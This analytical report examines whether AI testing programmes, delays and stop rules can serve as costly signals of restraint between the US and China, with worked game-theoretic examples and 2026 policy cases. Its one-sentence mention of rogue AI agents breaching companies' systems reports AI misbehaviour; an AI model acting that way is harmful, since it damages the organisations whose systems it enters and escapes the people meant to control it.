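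Signalling can leave a restrained state worse off than it would be without it. With the stakes used earlier, a rival slows down once it is two-thirds confident that the other side is restrained, so a rival that starts at 80% would slow down without seeing any testing programme. If that rival comes to expect 5 units of testing, the restrained state must do that much testing to get the trust it previously had without any. The rival still benefits, because it no longer slows down for unrestrained states.

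Employers in Spence's model arrive at a sensible standard because they hire repeatedly, see how each group of workers turns out, and revise their beliefs when they are wrong. The United States and China each have only the other to observe, so neither can learn from hundreds of cases what size of testing programme unrestrained states fail to build. If either wrongly trusts the other, it may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

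A programme too small to separate the types can still be of some use. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, analysed a crisis in which a challenger decides whether to escalate and a defender then gives in or resists. The challenger values victory at 10 and the status quo at 0. Escalating lowers a tough challenger's payoff by 5. If it lowers a weak challenger's payoff by 11, the weak challenger would end up worse off even if the defender gave in, so only tough challengers escalate. If it lowers the weak challenger's payoff by 7, a successful bluff still gains 3, and weak challengers sometimes try it. A defender who starts with enough doubt about the challenger's toughness still resists only 15% of the time, compared with 50% when escalation is free, and the probability of war falls in proportion.

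The base case behaves similarly at 2 units of testing. Suppose that 50 of 100 possible rivals are restrained. In one equilibrium, all 50 build the programme, 25 of the unrestrained ones build it too, and a state that sees a programme slows down 60% of the time. Since 50 of the 75 builders are restrained, seeing a programme raises the state's belief that its rival is restrained to two-thirds, where slowing down and racing are equally good. An unrestrained rival is indifferent between building and not building, because a 60% chance of gaining 10 is worth 6 and 2 units of testing cost it 6. This is better than a world without programmes, where belief stays at 50% and everyone races.

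### Honest signals can be cheap

The smallest testing programme that distinguishes a restrained state from an unrestrained one is *b*<sub>U</sub>/*c*<sub>U</sub>, which depends only on the unrestrained state. If testing costs the unrestrained state more, the restrained state can spend less.

| Unrestrained state's cost per unit | Smallest separating programme | What the restrained state spends on it |
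|---|---|---|
| 1 | None strictly separates | – |
| 3 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Biologists have argued for decades about what makes a signal reliable. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle, which holds that an ornament such as a peacock's tail is a reliable sign of quality because only a strong bird can bear the burden. On that view, the waste itself makes the signal reliable. Applied to governments, the principle would mean that a rival should believe a state only after the state has visibly suffered.

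Szabolcs Számadó, in *The Cost of Honesty and the Fallacy of the Handicap Principle* (2011), distinguished the cost to an honest signaller from the cost a cheat would incur. Only the second has to be high. Michael Lachmann, Számadó and Carl Bergstrom had already constructed examples in *Cost and Conflict in Animal Signals and Human Language* (2001) in which honest signals cost nothing, even though the animals' interests conflicted. In *The Handicap Principle* (2020), Dustin Penn and Számadó argued that Alan Grafen's 1990 mathematical model, which persuaded many biologists that Zahavi was right, does not support him. Honesty in Grafen's model comes from the different trade-offs that strong and weak animals face, and natural selection does not favour waste in general.

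Slantchev gives the example of a car warranty. The maker of a reliable car can offer a ten-year warranty at little expense because the car will rarely need repairs, but the maker of a bad car would have to pay for repairs for years. Buyers can therefore take the warranty as evidence that the car is reliable, even though it costs the honest manufacturer almost nothing.

For AI, this suggests looking for acts that resemble warranties. Admitting inspectors to a laboratory might be one. A state keeping its word would face some inconvenience and some risk to its secrets, while a state secretly racing would risk exposure.

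### Costs paid now and costs paid later

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) applied costly signalling to relations between states and distinguished two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs by spending now on something like mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by creating a cost they bear only if they break a commitment. This is usually punishment by a domestic audience, which political scientists call an audience cost.

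Leaders in Fearon's model do better on average by tying their hands, because they face a penalty only if they break their word. The method also makes war more likely, since a leader who faces too great a penalty for backing down may have to fight. With a promise of restraint, the danger is different: a government that had tied itself to a heavy penalty for cutting testing short might still be testing while its rival raced ahead.

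Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two kinds of cost differ both in when they come and in whether they depend on what the state does later. Sunk costs come now regardless of what the state does later, while tied-hands costs come later and depend on what it does. Quek added the other two combinations. Installment costs come later whatever the state does. Reducible costs come now, but the state recovers some or all of them if it does what it said it would. CSET sorted possible signals about AI into these four kinds.

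| Kind of cost | When the state pays | CSET's examples for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever happens | Test facilities; licensing and registration of algorithms |
| Tied hands | Later, only if it breaks its promise | Public pledges to test; policy statements; votes in international bodies |
| Installment | Later, whatever happens | Continuing verification; accounting for AI chips in data centres |
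| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | More interpretable models; new design principles; work on investment standards |

Most real signals combine several kinds of cost. Quek's example is an American nuclear base on an ally's territory, which shows a willingness to defend that ally. Building the base is a sunk cost and running it is an installment cost. He puts the total cost of the special construction needed to host nuclear weapons at existing local airbases at $384 million, and the upkeep of a single base's weapons at roughly $260 million a year. A national testing programme probably has both kinds of cost too. Its building is a one-off expense, but staff, computing time and the delay to each release recur for as long as the programme lasts.

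### Where testing fits

CSET's four categories are useful for asking what exactly makes a signal credible, but several of its placements are doubtful.

Money spent on a test facility is a sunk cost only if the state can't recover it. Concrete and specialised test ranges largely meet this condition, but computers don't, because a state can switch them from testing models to training them. Quek mentions but doesn't develop a reverse form of reducible cost, which makes it more expensive for a state to do what it said it would. A facility full of advanced chips could impose this kind of cost, because the state recovers its money by breaking its promise.

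In the base case, a programme of 5 units costs an unrestrained state 15, which is more than the rival's trust is worth to it. If 12 of the 15 went on chips that it later used for training, its real cost would be 3, and it would build the facility. A restrained state would keep its chips for testing and so pay the full 5. A rival should therefore give more weight to spending on things that are useful only for testing.

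A public pledge to test may not bind a government at all. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. They also cite a survey experiment by Takei, which found that the threat of such punishment, known as audience costs, can make assurances credible. A pledge to test may be more credible than most assurances, because voters who don't care whether China feels secure may still want their own government to prevent accidents. But those voters would be enforcing safety at home, and they might not object if the government tested its models thoroughly and used them to threaten China.

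Licensing rules look more like an installment cost than a sunk one. A legislature spends little when it passes them. Companies bear most of the expense, year after year, as they prepare applications and wait for approval, and a later government can repeal the rules before companies have incurred much of it.

Continuing inspection fits the definition of an installment cost, but Quek divides such costs into two groups. Some are unavoidable, as when dismantling a base would cost more than keeping it. Others depend on the sender's willingness to keep bearing them, and may need a further commitment to back them up. Inspection belongs in the second group because a host government can send the inspectors home. In Quek's experiments, the evidence that installment costs raised credibility was weaker than the evidence for the other kinds of cost.

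Inspection matters mainly because of what the inspector finds, not because it is expensive. Counting the chips in a data centre might cost very little and still reveal a great deal. The findings can be informative even if both types of state pay the same for the visit, because the inspector sees different things in each.

CSET classifies the cost of making models more interpretable, so that developers can understand their workings, as reducible. This is plausible if the promise concerns accidents, because a developer pays more at the start but saves money later by finding faults before they do damage. The classification fails if the promise concerns how a state will use its power, because a cost is reducible in Quek's sense only if recovering it depends on the state's behaviour. An aggressive state also benefits from finding faults in its weapons, so it would recover the same costs without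 keeping any promise.

Patell and Guest suggest a purer example, in which the United States would put assets in escrow, get them back if it kept a commitment to restraint, and lose them if it didn't. Suppose trust is again worth 10 to both types. If cheating were certain to be discovered, a deposit of slightly more than 10 would deter an unrestrained state. If the chance of discovery were only 50%, the deposit would have to exceed 20. A restrained state would lose only the use of the assets while they were in escrow, unless the holder wrongly accused it of cheating. Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising signals, but they warn that a big enough deposit may be impractical and that governments have little experience with such arrangements.

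### Reassurance costs honest states something

Fearon and Slantchev mainly studied signals of resolve, with which a state tries to show that it will fight. A state that invests in AI testing to calm its rival wants to show nearly the opposite. Andrew Kydd modelled this problem in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). In his model, two states each wonder whether the other would return cooperation or exploit it. Either state can start with a concession large enough that an exploiter would not make it, but small enough that a trustworthy state would risk it. Kydd applied the model to the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev made a series of concessions to the West.

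The payoffs from the previous section can illustrate his reasoning. Each state gets 4 if both restrain and 2 if both race. A state that restrains alone gets 0. An unrestrained state gets 5 for racing alone, and a restrained state gets 3. Each state thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is restrained, so even restrained states would race in a single round.

The contest now has two stages, the first carrying 60% of the stakes. A restrained state holds back in the second stage only if both sides held back in the first. We assume that in the first stage, restrained rivals hold back and unrestrained rivals race. The average payoffs over both stages are as follows.

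| | Opens by holding back | Opens by racing |
|---|---|---|
| Restrained state | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Unrestrained state | 2.6 | 2.9 |

The restrained state does better by holding back. It gets the full 4 against another restrained state. Against an unrestrained one, it gets nothing in the first stage but then protects itself and gets 0.8 in the second. The unrestrained state does better by racing at once, because pretending to be restrained would give up its best chance to exploit a trusting rival. Each type therefore reveals itself in the first stage.

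With these payoffs, the opening concession must carry more than half but less than two-thirds of the stakes. If it carried less, an unrestrained state would hold back at first and exploit the other side later, and if it carried more, the restrained state would be too frightened to go first. This range is narrow, so a small error about the other side's payoffs could change the result.

Kydd's concession works because it leaves the state that makes it open to exploitation. Much of an AI testing programme, such as hiring evaluators, gives a rival no such opening. Delaying a model's use for testing does, if the state really holds back a model it could have used, so the delay may resemble Kydd's concession more closely than spending on facilities and staff does.

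This exposure hurts honest states too. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that signals of resolve are often harmless, or even beneficial, to a state that means what it says. A leader who intends to fight loses nothing by promising to, and troops sent to a disputed border are useful if war comes. Reassurance usually has neither advantage, because a state that cuts its forces, passes up an easy chance to expand, or limits itself to defensive weapons when offensive ones work better also becomes weaker against third parties.

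Yoder also points out that domestic audiences often value a reputation for toughness, and that in experiments they punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for breaking threats, or not at all. Even a peaceful government may therefore be reluctant to send the only signals that would be convincing. Aggressive states can then pass as peaceful more easily, because they have only weak signals to imitate.

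This could prevent separation in the base case. Suppose that delay leaves a restrained state more exposed to some third country with advanced AI, and that this doubles its cost of testing from 1 to 2 a unit. The largest programme it would build then falls from 10 units to 5. If its cost rose to 3 a unit, the same as the unrestrained state's, no programme would strictly separate the two. If the delay also raised the unrestrained state's cost, some of the gap could remain. The biologists established that a low-cost honest signal is possible in theory, but a government worried about its security may not be able to find one.

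### When paying means the opposite

In all these models, a costly act indicates the type for which it is less costly. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) shows that a rule made in advance can change what the act indicates. In its model, a defender publicly commits to a rule before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute. The rule specifies which action the defender will take if it turns out to be resolute and which if it does not. The defender remains free to decide whether to fight.

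Under such a rule, the action no longer has to be expensive enough to deter imitation, because the defender can't imitate. The resolved and unresolved types only need to act differently, so one does nothing and the other takes the cheapest visible action. To save money, the defender assigns that action to the less likely type. If the defender is more likely than not to be resolved, the unresolved type takes the action, so spending reveals a lack of resolve.

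Suppose the visible action costs 0.1 and the defender has an 80% chance of being resolved. If only the resolved type takes the action, the expected cost is 0.08. If only the unresolved type takes it, the expected cost is 0.02, and the challenger learns just as much.

Their model concerns resolve, but a similar rule for AI is easy to imagine. A country could require independent tests before every major release and let its government skip them only by publishing a formal waiver. If most of that country's governments were restrained, they would usually signal restraint by not filing waivers. Filing one would take a little effort, and rivals would learn from it that the government had decided to race.

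The difficulty is making a government follow the rule once it has a reason not to. An unrestrained government would prefer to skip both the tests and the waiver. Sawada and colleagues propose enforcing the rule through laws, in countries where the executive obeys them, or through automated systems that carry out the prescribed action. They cite the American DEFCON system of military alert levels as a partial precedent because it ties levels of threat to prepared and visible measures. During the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told colleagues that the Soviet Union would notice at once if the United States lowered its alert, and that the alert was using up many spare parts.

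The rival must also know the rule and believe that it is binding. For example, a Chinese agency might have to order extra tests whenever the leadership approves a risky deployment. An American analyst who did not know this might take a burst of testing as a sign of caution.

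## Whether testing costs an unrestrained state more

In the base case, each unit of testing costs the restrained state 1 and the unrestrained state 3, and separation depends on that difference. The difference most likely comes from delay, since losing a month should matter more to a state determined to win than to one content to go slowly. But an unrestrained state also wants AI systems that work, and it may test them for that reason alone.

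### What testing costs

Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, estimated that a high-quality set of tests before a model's release would cost about $235,000. That would have added 0.12% to the cost of training Google's Gemini model, which was roughly $191 million, not counting staff, and 0.3% to the $78 million cost of training GPT-4. Wilson, who favoured compulsory testing, acknowledged that the arithmetic was rough, and models can do much more now than in 2024, so there is more to test. Even so, the estimate would have to be far too low for money to be a serious obstacle, especially if training a leading model costs $1 billion by 2027, as a forecast she cites predicts.

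| Cost of testing one model | Share of a $191 million training run | Share of a $1 billion training run |
|---|---|---|
| $235,000 (Wilson's estimate) | 0.12% | 0.02% |
| $2.35 million (ten times as much) | 1.2% | 0.24% |
| $23.5 million (a hundred times as much) | 12% | 2.4% |

Few public figures exist on how many evaluators developers employ. If a developer employed 100 evaluators at $500,000 a year each, it would spend $50 million a year, or 5% of the cost of a billion-dollar training run. That is a large sum, but a company or government that can pay for the training run can also pay for the evaluators.

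The time that testing takes is more contentious. In May 2026 the White House was preparing an executive order that would ask developers to give the government access to certain models for 90 days before release. The industry objected, and the order that Trump signed in June cut the period to 30 days, according to PPC Land. Fortune (2026) suggested that a longer period might have seemed too burdensome for such a competitive industry. Trump had cancelled an earlier signing event because he disliked the text, and told reporters that he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way" of the American lead. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, wanted reviews to take "a few days or a few weeks".

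A delay of a few weeks can cost a developer far more than the tests themselves. Suppose a model cost $1 billion to train and competitors will overtake it in ten months. By a rough calculation, each month of waiting wastes about $100 million of the investment, more than 400 times Wilson's estimate for the tests. The true loss may be smaller, because a developer can prepare a launch while the government examines the model.

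A late release also need not hold up the developer, which has the model all along, or a government with early access. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the European Union and 7% in the United Kingdom. Europeans waited 71 days for the consumer version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the top-ranked model. These delays were not for testing as such, but they show that the public can be kept waiting for a model its developer already has.

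### Too cheap to slow anyone down

Wilson was answering American executives and politicians who feared that compulsory testing would help China win. She argued that testing costs too little to slow innovation, that it makes defence technology more reliable, and that security agencies can use a model before the public gets it. She concluded that "there is no tradeoff" between safety and American primacy.

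To win support at home, advocates of testing say that it is no sacrifice. But an official in Beijing who accepted this argument would learn very little from American testing, because a United States that meant to race would test its models too. Testing is informative to a foreign rival only if some governments would find it too great a sacrifice.

The tests that Wilson priced are cheap for careful and reckless developers alike, so paying for them doesn't show rivals that a developer is careful. A cheap signal can still be convincing if it would cost a less careful sender more. For example, a warranty on a reliable car costs its maker little, but it convinces buyers because the same warranty would cost the maker of an unreliable car more.

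### Delay as the real cost

*To regulate or not*, a model of an AI race published in 2019, treats the expense of safety and the loss of speed as separate costs. In the model, developers must complete a number of steps to win. Careful developers pay a direct cost at each step and complete one step per round, while careless ones avoid the cost and move faster. If careless developers are one and a half times as fast and the race has 30 steps, they finish in 20 rounds and careful ones in 30, so the careful developer would lose even if the direct cost were close to zero.

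A state that cares most about winning has the most to lose from delay, which seems to support the premise, but it also has the most to gain from slowing its rival. Suppose that a month of testing persuades a rival to slow down by three months. A state that cares only about its lead gains a net two months, and the more it values the lead, the more attractive testing becomes. In the separation condition, a greater desire to win raises both *b*<sub>U</sub> and *c*<sub>U</sub>. Such a state would refuse to test only if testing took more than three months, and a restrained state would accept that much delay only if it were willing to lose ground.

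How much a developer loses by delaying also depends on the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three identical AI companies that compete for a prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Each company accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard, roughly the sum of the monthly risks, by at least 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule chosen for the companies' joint benefit, a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough. These figures come from an illustrative scenario and concern companies, not states. Still, the companies have the same preferences, and each resists delay because the others are racing. A restrained state with a racing rival would face similar pressure not to delay.

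A state's position in the race may matter as much as its type. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gave pairs of players repeated choices between safe and unsafe development, where the unsafe choice brought faster progress and a growing private risk. Players who fell behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. If governments behave similarly, a restrained state that is behind may cut its tests short, while an unrestrained state that is ahead has time to test thoroughly. Suppose that being behind doubles the restrained state's cost per unit of testing from 1 to 2, and that being ahead halves the unrestrained state's cost from 3 to 1.5. Testing would then cost the unrestrained state less, and a rival could easily mistake testing made possible by a lead for a sign of restraint.

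### GPT-4 and Claude

In a case study, CSET examined what companies signal by how they develop and release language models. Its examples include Anthropic's decision to delay the release of its chatbot Claude and OpenAI's publication, alongside GPT-4, of a system card, which describes a model's risks and the work done to reduce them.

The system card took time to write and could embarrass OpenAI by listing its model's faults, but a company that wanted only to look careful could have published one too. Anthropic gave up more by delaying Claude, because it could have released the model before ChatGPT and probably attracted a great deal of attention and investment. A company that cared mainly about being first would not have waited. In Quek's terms, the loss resembled an installment cost that depends on the sender's willingness to keep bearing it, since it grew with each month of waiting and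 Anthropic could have ended it at any time.

Anthropic's delay was a weak signal to others, though. Outsiders can't easily see that a company is holding back a product they have never used, and a company may also delay because its product isn't ready or it lacks the computers to serve customers. The delay also didn't prevent a race, since OpenAI released ChatGPT first.

CSET also warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that their interests may differ from their home country's. Anthropic's delay is therefore some evidence about Anthropic but very little about the United States. The same caution applies to more recent decisions to restrict access to models. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) summarises a TIME article on how leading companies increasingly restrict access to their strongest models, including Claude Mythos.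 A foreign government that sees such a restriction has to consider whether the company's own government still has access.

### When an unrestrained state tests for its own reasons

Suppose each unit of testing costs an unrestrained state 3 but returns 2.2, because tests make its weapons more reliable and reveal abilities it can use. Its net cost falls to 0.8 a unit, while the restrained state's stays at 1. The rival's trust is still worth 10 to each state. The unrestrained state can now gain by imitating up to 12.5 units of testing (10/0.8), but the restrained state will fund no more than 10.

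| Size of programme | Restrained state's net gain | Unrestrained state's net gain | Who builds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +5 | +6 | Both |
| 9 | +1 | +2.8 | Both |
| 11 | −1 | +1.2 | Unrestrained only |
| 13 | −3 | −0.4 | Neither |

No testing programme now shows that a state is restrained. A programme of 11 units would show that a state is unrestrained, because only an unrestrained state would find it worth building.

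The example assumes that the unrestrained state gains more from testing than the restrained one does. If testing returned an extra 0.5 per unit to both, their costs would be 2.5 and 0.5, and separation would become easier, since any programme between 4 and 20 units would achieve it. If trust is worth the same to both states, separation fails when the unrestrained state's side benefits exceed the restrained state's by 2 or more per unit. It also fails when both states' benefits are 3 or more per unit, because each would then test as much as it could regardless of what its rival believed.

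Testing makes products more reliable, which probably benefits restrained and unrestrained states about equally. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) gives the example of self-driving cars, which consumers are unlikely to buy unless they are both capable and safe. That is true in aggressive and peaceful countries alike. Reliable weapons are worth more to a government that expects to use them, although a purely defensive army also needs weapons that work. The benefit that differs most between the two kinds of state may be knowledge of what a model can do. If an evaluator measures how well a model breaks into computer networks, a restrained government learns what to defend against, while an unrestrained one learns what it could use in an attack.

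The value of political control probably depends less on whether a state is restrained than on how its government rules at home. A government that wants to control what chatbots tell its citizens will test them before release, whatever its intentions towards other countries. If control were worth 3.5 a unit to both types of state, both would build the largest testing programme they could, and rivals would learn nothing from it.

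Side benefits probably also shrink as testing expands, since the first tests find the worst faults. Suppose side benefits cover the cost of the first 4 units for either type, and each further unit has a net cost of 1 for the restrained state and 3 for the unrestrained one. The smallest programme that separates the two types then rises from 3.33 units to 7.33. A rival should therefore discount testing that any sensible government would do anyway, and judge the programme by how far it goes beyond that.

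### Motives in Beijing and Washington

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require security assessments and algorithm filings for services with "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization". The Cyberspace Administration of China manages the registries, and the system is closely tied to content restrictions and state supervision (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*).

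China's filing rules apply according to a service's influence on the public. A harmless chatbot with many users may therefore need a filing, while a dangerous model that a military laboratory uses only internally may not. Companies bear real costs, but both a restrained and an unrestrained government in Beijing would want to control services that influence the public, so the rules are weak evidence of which one is in power. The common safety test that Chinese authorities began to build in July 2026 could be stronger evidence if it covers dangers that matter abroad, such as loss of control, and applies to models that the state itself wants.

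The United States tests models for a different mix of reasons. The June order creates a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The government then asks developers for up to 30 days' access to those models before the developers release them to trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the government cannot approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

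There are good defensive reasons for this. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finalised the framework for these tests in August, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies' systems. CAISI's earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI found vulnerabilities that the companies then fixed, according to Carvao. But the order's stated aims also include a plan "to cultivate America's advanced AI-enabled capabilities", quoted in EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). The NSA both protects American networks and spies on foreign ones. During the 30 days, it can learn what a new model does while the public and foreign governments wait, so a period that delays the developer may benefit the state.

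Outsiders also could not easily examine the tests to see which motive dominates. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House announced the framework without disclosing its text, metrics or start date. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found the document still unpublished on 10 September.

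The Federation of American Scientists article objects that the NSA is checking models against its own standard. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as the one run by MITRE, act as independent assessors. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers, and they already have secure facilities and staff. They could well catch mistakes, but they would do less to reassure Beijing because they work under contract to the US Department of Defense.

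On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with executives of six companies: Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The accord relies on the companies themselves and creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

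In December the companies agreed to hire the auditors and form the internal teams by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord also doesn't define who may serve as an auditor or what independence requires, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter standards, but the accord does leave both points undefined.

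These audits may still make accidents less likely, but they are a weak signal from the American government, because the companies pay for them and the government gives up nothing. The accord asks companies to make sure their models don't hack into systems "in unintended ways". A government that planned to hack into foreign systems deliberately could readily support that.

| | What brings a model under review | Power to stop a release | Why an unrestrained government might want it |
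|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2023 rules | A public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people | Providers must complete an assessment and a filing | Control of information |
| US order of June 2026 | Advanced hacking ability, by a classified standard | None | Early knowledge of what models can do |
| White House Accord | A signatory trains or deploys a frontier model | None | Fewer accidents without new laws |

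### Cheaper safety can mean a faster race

In the economic model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, each developer divides a limited resource between safety and performance. The parameter *θ* measures how much an increase in performance reduces safety. If *θ* is 0.5, a 10% rise in performance lowers safety by about 5% unless the developer puts more of the resource into safety. A high *θ* means a large "safety tax", the performance a developer must give up to keep its systems safe. If *θ* is zero or negative, the tax is small or absent. Where the tax is small, even careless developers have little reason to neglect safety, so a rival learns little from seeing them invest in it.

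Better testing methods could lower the tax, which would normally be good news. But a developer that can make a fast system safer at less expense also has less reason to go slowly, much as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Gan's model gives some idea of the size of this effect. At the start, the three companies put 50% of their computing power into making models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If safety research becomes more productive, they race harder:

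| Productivity of safety research | Risk if companies kept their old pace | Share of computing power they put into capability | Risk at their new pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 25% higher | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 50% higher | 51% | 78% | 59% |

Faster racing cancels between about a quarter and a third of the reduction in risk from better tests. Better tests still make the world safer, at least in this model. But the result is a problem for anyone who treats testing as a sign that a state will slow down, because a rival that sees a state improve its testing methods may reasonably expect faster releases.

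Spending more on safety has a similar limit. When every company in Gan's model raises safety's share of computing power from 5% to 25%, the racing companies take computing power from their customers and put 75% of the total into capability. Risk falls to 54%, but it would fall to 4% if a common rule also limited their speed. Gan therefore expects the accord's audits to reduce risk somewhat without slowing the race.

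### Tests that can stop a release

Testing may cost an unrestrained state little, but the state could lose a great deal by failing a test if failure had consequences. A stop rule is a commitment, made before the results are known, to hold back any model that crosses a defined line until its developer has fixed the problem. Wilson's proposal includes such a rule, under which Congress could allow a release only if the model passed its tests or the developer introduced suitable safeguards. The tests for Gemini might then cost $235,000, but the model that could be held back would have cost $191 million.

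A promise to hold back dangerous models would burden an unrestrained state more than a restrained one. The restrained state would hold back most of those models anyway, while the unrestrained state would have to give up the systems it most wanted to use.

Suppose each state runs a programme of 5 units, with net costs per unit of 1 for the restrained state and 0.8 for the unrestrained one, as before. A stop rule now gives each state a 20% chance of losing the use of an important model. The model is worth 40 to the unrestrained state, which would deploy it despite the danger, but only 5 to the restrained state, which fears an accident.

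| | Value of being trusted | Net cost of testing | Expected loss from the stop rule | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained state | 10 | 5 | 1 | +4 |
| Unrestrained state | 10 | 4 | 8 | −2 |

The stop rule restores separation even though testing alone costs the unrestrained state less. But if that state could secretly use half of the models it claimed to have stopped, its expected loss would fall to 4 and it would gain 2 by imitating a restrained state. The rule therefore has to bind the government as well as the companies, which is harder to arrange. If it covered only public releases, the armed forces could still use a model that failed testing because it was too good at hacking, even though the developer could not sell it to the public.

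The choice of threshold also matters, because an unrestrained government would favour one so high that no useful model ever crossed it. A rule that has never stopped anything is weak evidence of what a government will do when stopping requires a large sacrifice. A rival will learn more from the first time a state gives up a valuable model under its own rule than from years of successful tests, provided that the rival can find out about it.

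Neither the June order nor the accord contains such a rule, and voluntary ones have not always lasted. In February 2026 Anthropic, perhaps the developer most closely associated with safety, dropped from its Responsible Scaling Policy a promise to pause development or delay releases when its safety measures lagged behind its models. Gan's model may help explain why a company might hesitate to stop alone. When one of the three companies in the model cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement that a rule for all three would bring.

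A restrained state might also refuse an unconditional stop rule, for fear of losing the race to a rival without one. It could instead promise to stop for as long as its rival kept an equivalent rule. That promise would be less dangerous for the state, but each side would have to check whether the other had stopped.

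## Whether careful testing shows peaceful intent

A state that holds back every unsafe model may still want to use the safe ones against its rivals. Foreign governments therefore have reason to fear a deliberate attack as well as an accident.

Testing can reduce rivals' fear of an accident, but it may increase their fear of an attack, because a weapon that works as intended is more dangerous to its targets. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect states and their leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. A system that reliably served those interests would be unlikely to escape control, but rivals might have more to fear from it than from an unreliable one.

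Patell and Guest mention permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The locks make an accidental or rogue launch less likely, but they constrain individuals rather than the military as a whole. A Soviet planner could have welcomed American locks and still feared an American first strike.

On 3 January 2026, American special forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. They used Anthropic's AI model Claude during the operation, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Scientific American cites. Axios could not confirm exactly what Claude did (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, 2026). No Americans died, but Cuba and Venezuela said that the raid killed dozens of their soldiers and security personnel.

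Anthropic was confident that the military had complied with its usage rules. It wanted to keep its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Foreign governments could therefore believe that Anthropic is careful and still expect the United States to use Claude against them.

The Pentagon also wanted fewer limits. OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift their guardrails for ordinary users when working with the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). A senior defence official said the department might legally compel Anthropic to supply a model without any safeguards (Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026)). A rival can't assume that a company's published test results describe the model the armed forces use.

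Yoder describes a more general form of this problem. States often can't tell which issue a signal concerns, and a hostile state will encourage the most reassuring interpretation. In the 1930s, Nazi Germany said its aggression was meant to reunite ethnic Germans and hid its plans for wider conquest. Similarly, a government planning to act against its rivals would be glad if they took its safety work as proof of goodwill, even if it tests only to protect its own cities.

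### What an unrestrained state gains from peace

Patell and Guest adapted Fearon's signalling model to a future in which one state gains a decisive strategic advantage through AI. If the United States is that state and China is its rival, the game has four steps:

1. The United States is either restrained or unrestrained. It knows which, but China knows only the probability of each.
2. The United States chooses how costly a signal to send, and it may send none.
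3. China sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which means attacking now to avoid facing a stronger opponent later. If it attacks, the game ends.
4. If China doesn't attack, the United States gains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it by threatening China's survival.

Suppose a preventive war would cost each side 10. Dominating China is worth 30 to an unrestrained United States and nothing to a restrained one, and being dominated would cost China 50. The payoffs before subtracting the cost of any signal are as follows.

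| | Restrained United States | Unrestrained United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| China attacks early | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| No attack, and the United States holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No attack, and the United States exploits its advantage | 0 | +30 | −50 |

China will attack if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the United States is unrestrained, because a 20% chance of losing 50 is as bad as a certain loss of 10. If China starts out more suspicious than that, even a restrained United States needs to reassure it.

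Suppose the United States tries to show restraint through a sunk cost, such as spending on tests. A restrained government would pay up to 10, the cost of the war it hopes to avoid. An unrestrained government would pay up to 40, because peace would save it the same 10 and also let it gain 30 by exploiting its advantage. It will therefore match any amount a restrained government would spend, so China learns nothing from the spending. Installment costs fail too, because the government pays them whether or not it exploits its advantage.

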